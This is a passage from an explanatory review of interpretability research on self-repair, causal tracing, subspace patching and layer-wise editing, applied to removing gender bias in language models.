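Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the score of the model's top-ranked word. They then replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts.

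After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. For example, ablating layer 18 caused layer 20 to partly take over. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. An earlier explanation for such backups was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

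McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on factual prompts, while Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the actual change in the score minus the change in the head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the example with two heads, it is −0.5 − (−1.2) = 0.7.

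For many heads in later layers, other components partly compensated when the head was removed, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes they overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. By a rough estimate, normalisation alone made up for around 30% of a head's contribution. A few neurons made up for much of the rest, but which neurons did so depended on the text. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. A developer would therefore struggle to identify which backup components to delete along with a head.

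Rushing and Nanda suspect that some self-repair is a side effect of ablation, which puts the model in states that no text would produce, so they advise against setting outputs to zero. If they are right, ablation is a less reliable guide to how the intact model works. Self-repair would still be a problem for debiasing by ablation, because the edited model is in such a state whenever it runs.

Layers also counteract each other in unedited models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's output tended to point partly against that of the layer before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Phi. The opposition emerged during pre-training and grew when the researchers doubled the earlier layer's output.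 When they removed that output from the next layer's input, that layer sometimes added some of it back, mostly early in the network.

They also estimated how a layer responds to small changes in its input. Along certain directions, a change d makes the layer add λd, and λ was close to −1 for many of the strongest components of the previous layer's output. If a small gender component g lies along a direction where λ = −1, deleting it changes the input by −g, and the next layer adds (−1)(−g) = g, which restores it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the same effect may help explain why steering often needs very large multiples of a vector. But the estimate holds only for small changes, and they didn't check whether λ is close to −1 along a gender direction.

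None of these three studies tested gender bias. The closest evidence is Vig and colleagues' WinoBias test, where the separate effects of GPT-2's attention heads nearly added up to their joint effect. Strong compensation should have made the joint effect much larger than the sum. This is some evidence against self-repair of this bias, but the test didn't switch any heads off. GPT-2 also lacks the correction between neighbouring layers that most of the newer families show, though it does have backup heads, which earlier researchers found in a task about completing sentences with the right name. How strongly current models would compensate for a deleted gender component is still unknown.

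### Three ways to choose a pronoun

Redundancy can also mean that different mechanisms lead to the same word. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies texts that introduce a technician who uses "they", then a customer who uses "she", and then mention the technician again with the pronoun missing. A model could choose "they" because the text links it to the technician (group binding), "she" because it is the most recent pronoun (recency), or "he" because of a stereotype about technicians.

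In six models, they searched for a subspace behind each of the three mechanisms, using distributed alignment search, the method Nguyen and Tan used for race. All three searches partly succeeded. At the best layer, patching the stereotype subspace produced the predicted pronoun in 60% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

The best layer often differed among the three. In Qwen2.5-7B, stereotype worked best at layer 7 and the other two at layer 14, while in Llama-3.1-8B all three worked best at layer 8. The exact depths are uncertain, partly because the paper gives stereotype's best layer in OLMo-2-7B as 14 in one place and 0 in another. Still, an edit at a single layer could easily miss a mechanism whose main effect is at another layer.

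Trinley and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula, which they report explains 91% to 99.5% of the behaviour of ten models. These figures measure how similar the formula's probabilities for "he", "she" and "they" are to the model's own after patching, with 1 meaning identical. They are not the share of pronouns the formula predicts correctly. The similarity score can be high even when the probabilities differ substantially. For example, if a model's probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10% and the formula's are 50%, 30% and 20%, the score is still about 0.97. Leaving out the stereotype lowered the score by 0.003 to 0.056, and group binding alone scored between 0.70 and 0.98. The high scores are therefore compatible with all three mechanisms being at work, but they are weak evidence that each one is needed.

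The evidence that stereotypes overlap with correct pronoun use matters more for debiasing. Trinley and colleagues tested each subspace on data designed for the other mechanisms. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B's subspaces for group binding, stereotype and recency scored 0.94, 0.81 and 0.53. On another, they scored 0.32, 0.39 and 0.90. Other models showed a similar but less regular pattern. The group binding and stereotype subspaces behave almost like a single subspace, so deleting the stereotype subspace would probably also damage the link between the technician and "they".

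They propose that both mechanisms use the same attention heads, which copy an occupation and its pronoun as a unit. To find these heads, they patched each head's output between texts with the sentences in different orders. They then zeroed the selected heads and measured how often the model still chose the pronoun given in the text.

| Model | Heads zeroed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads (points) |
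|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 94% | 16% | −7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 80% | 16% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 88% | 30% | −7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 98% | 70% | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 98% | 86% | −2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 100% | 96% | −4 |

In the first three models, a small set of heads is clearly necessary for using the right pronoun. Later layers didn't make up for the loss of these heads, so self-repair doesn't always restore what ablation removes. Llama-3.1-8B, however, hardly needed the selected heads. The test used 50 examples per model and measured only whether the model copied the stated pronoun. The overlapping subspaces suggest that the same heads also carry stereotypes, which could be tested directly by counting stereotyped pronouns after the same ablation.

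Recency seemed to involve many heads, each with a small effect, except in Qwen2.5-7B, where zeroing a single head that copies recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. The mechanisms compete, so weakening one lets another determine the output. If a developer weakened the stereotype's influence in a text with two people, the model might use the most recent pronoun instead, which could be just as wrong.

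### What neuron ablation left behind

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* found that ablating the output of attention heads barely changed StereoSet scores. It also searched GPT-2 for individual stereotype neurons by dividing each neuron's activation on a stereotyped word by its activation on the alternatives. The ratios went as high as about 700,000, but a ratio can be that large simply because the activation on the alternatives is close to zero, so it is poor evidence of a specialised neuron.

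The study then zeroed the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each of three parts of the model (the embeddings, the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks), one at a time. On average, this made the stereotyped word between 0.01% and 0.03% less likely. Between 41% and 51% of the ablations made it more likely.

The study's explanation is that many components support the same direction. In its invented example, the ablated neurons supply half of the signal along that direction, and the other half continues through the residual stream. For gender, a probe on the embeddings alone was 66% accurate, so later heads could also copy some of the association from the original words again.

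This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it against a simpler one, that the probe used these neurons but the model never did. Training a new probe on the residual stream after the ablation would help distinguish the two. If the new probe still detected the stereotype, the signal would have survived in other components, though the model might not use it there either.

### Why locating and editing can come apart

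If many layers can influence an answer, an edit to one layer may succeed even if that layer contributed little to the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

The researchers located each fact with causal tracing, which adds random noise to the vectors of the subject, such as "Space Needle", until the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original values at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact. Separately, the researchers edited a layer's weights to make the model state something false, and measured how well the edit worked.

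For ROME, the best-known editing method, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13).

Part of the reason may be that ROME nearly always works. Its success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact, the goal closest to debiasing. Across all combinations, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. They suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so, so an edit to another layer can override what the model has stored.

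These results concern facts, not bias, and whole layers rather than heads or directions. If they carry over, they weaken a common argument in debiasing papers. Researchers may locate bias in a layer, edit that layer, observe less bias, and conclude that they found the right location. But the edit might have worked equally well in a layer they had ruled out. To check, they would need to make the same edit in other layers and compare the results.

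### Can a patch create its own route?

The same worry applies to subspaces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can change an answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output using three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

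Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no influence on the output, and the second could influence the output but is always zero. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the values from a run on 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have found where the network stores x, although it did not change the third unit.

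Projection removal can mislead in the same way. Deleting that direction from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is −x + x = 0 for every input. x is still in the third unit, and the edit has only made the second unit cancel it, but the usual test would count the deletion as a complete success. In a language model, a deletion that brought a gender gap to zero in this way could fail on a different prompt where the two terms no longer cancelled.

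Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model must name the person who receives something. Patching a trained direction in one feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the entire block increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the effect shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test (127.5%, down from 140.7%), and they consider such directions less prone to the problem.

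In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that real representations naturally vary along directions that later components ignore, so a faithful direction can also fail the test. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the feed-forward direction changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components can share a signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

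To show that the test can reject a faithful direction, Wu and colleagues apply it to the third unit of the small network. They calculate that once the ineffective part of the direction is removed, patching changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. But they don't rescale the shortened direction to length 1, as patching along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. So does the combined direction, because a network with a single output has only one direction that can affect that output. The small network therefore illustrates the problem but can't show whether the test detects it.

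Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make the dispute easier to settle by asking when part of a representation can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 case, the rest of the feed-forward block would have to contribute roughly −8 − 46.7 ≈ −55%.

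They trace most such excesses to training. Distributed alignment search usually trains a subspace to make the new answer as likely as possible, so it favours subspaces with exaggerated effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one trained direction just before the output changed the model's judgement of a film review three times as much as replacing the whole input did. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole input removed most of the excess. Inside the network, trained directions had effects even at places where patching the whole representation had no significant effect.

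Their remedy is to compare every trained subspace with a patch of the whole representation at the same place. This check would be useful for the race subspace that Nguyen and Tan trained on admissions decisions and for the pronoun subspaces. Karvonen and Marks's gender directions are less prone to this problem because they are computed from averages of representations, not trained on the decision.

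### What an edit at every layer can achieve

The architecture also gives local editing some advantages. The residual stream is a sum, so whatever an edit subtracts stays subtracted unless a later layer replaces it. McGrath and colleagues found that later attention layers hardly changed after an ablation, apart from the one that compensated for it. This compensation was incomplete on average, so deleting an important part usually had some effect. Models also represent many concepts almost linearly, which is why removing one well-chosen direction can stop linear probes from detecting gender.

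Repeating the edit after every layer solves much of the remaining problem. If both heads in the example write the stereotype along the same direction, the repeated edit removes the first head's 1.2 and also the 1.0 that the later head adds in response. Affine concept editing repeats its edit in this way. Shan and Mueller removed features at every other layer in their Winogender test, and bias fell with few side effects.

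Repeating the edit across layers prevents the model from rebuilding gender information along the edited directions, but a later layer can still compute gender nonlinearly or raise the score of "she" along another direction. Editing only some layers leaves more ways to rebuild this information, which may be one reason why much of the stereotype survived Limisiewicz and colleagues' edit.

The defence therefore supports only the claim that a small edit, repeated throughout the network, can suppress a particular use of gender information, such as the effect of an applicant's name on a hiring decision. This is weaker than the claim that the bias can be removed. The edit can work even if dozens of layers contribute to the bias and none of them stores it. A developer can use it without knowing where the bias comes from, but has to apply it whenever the model runs.
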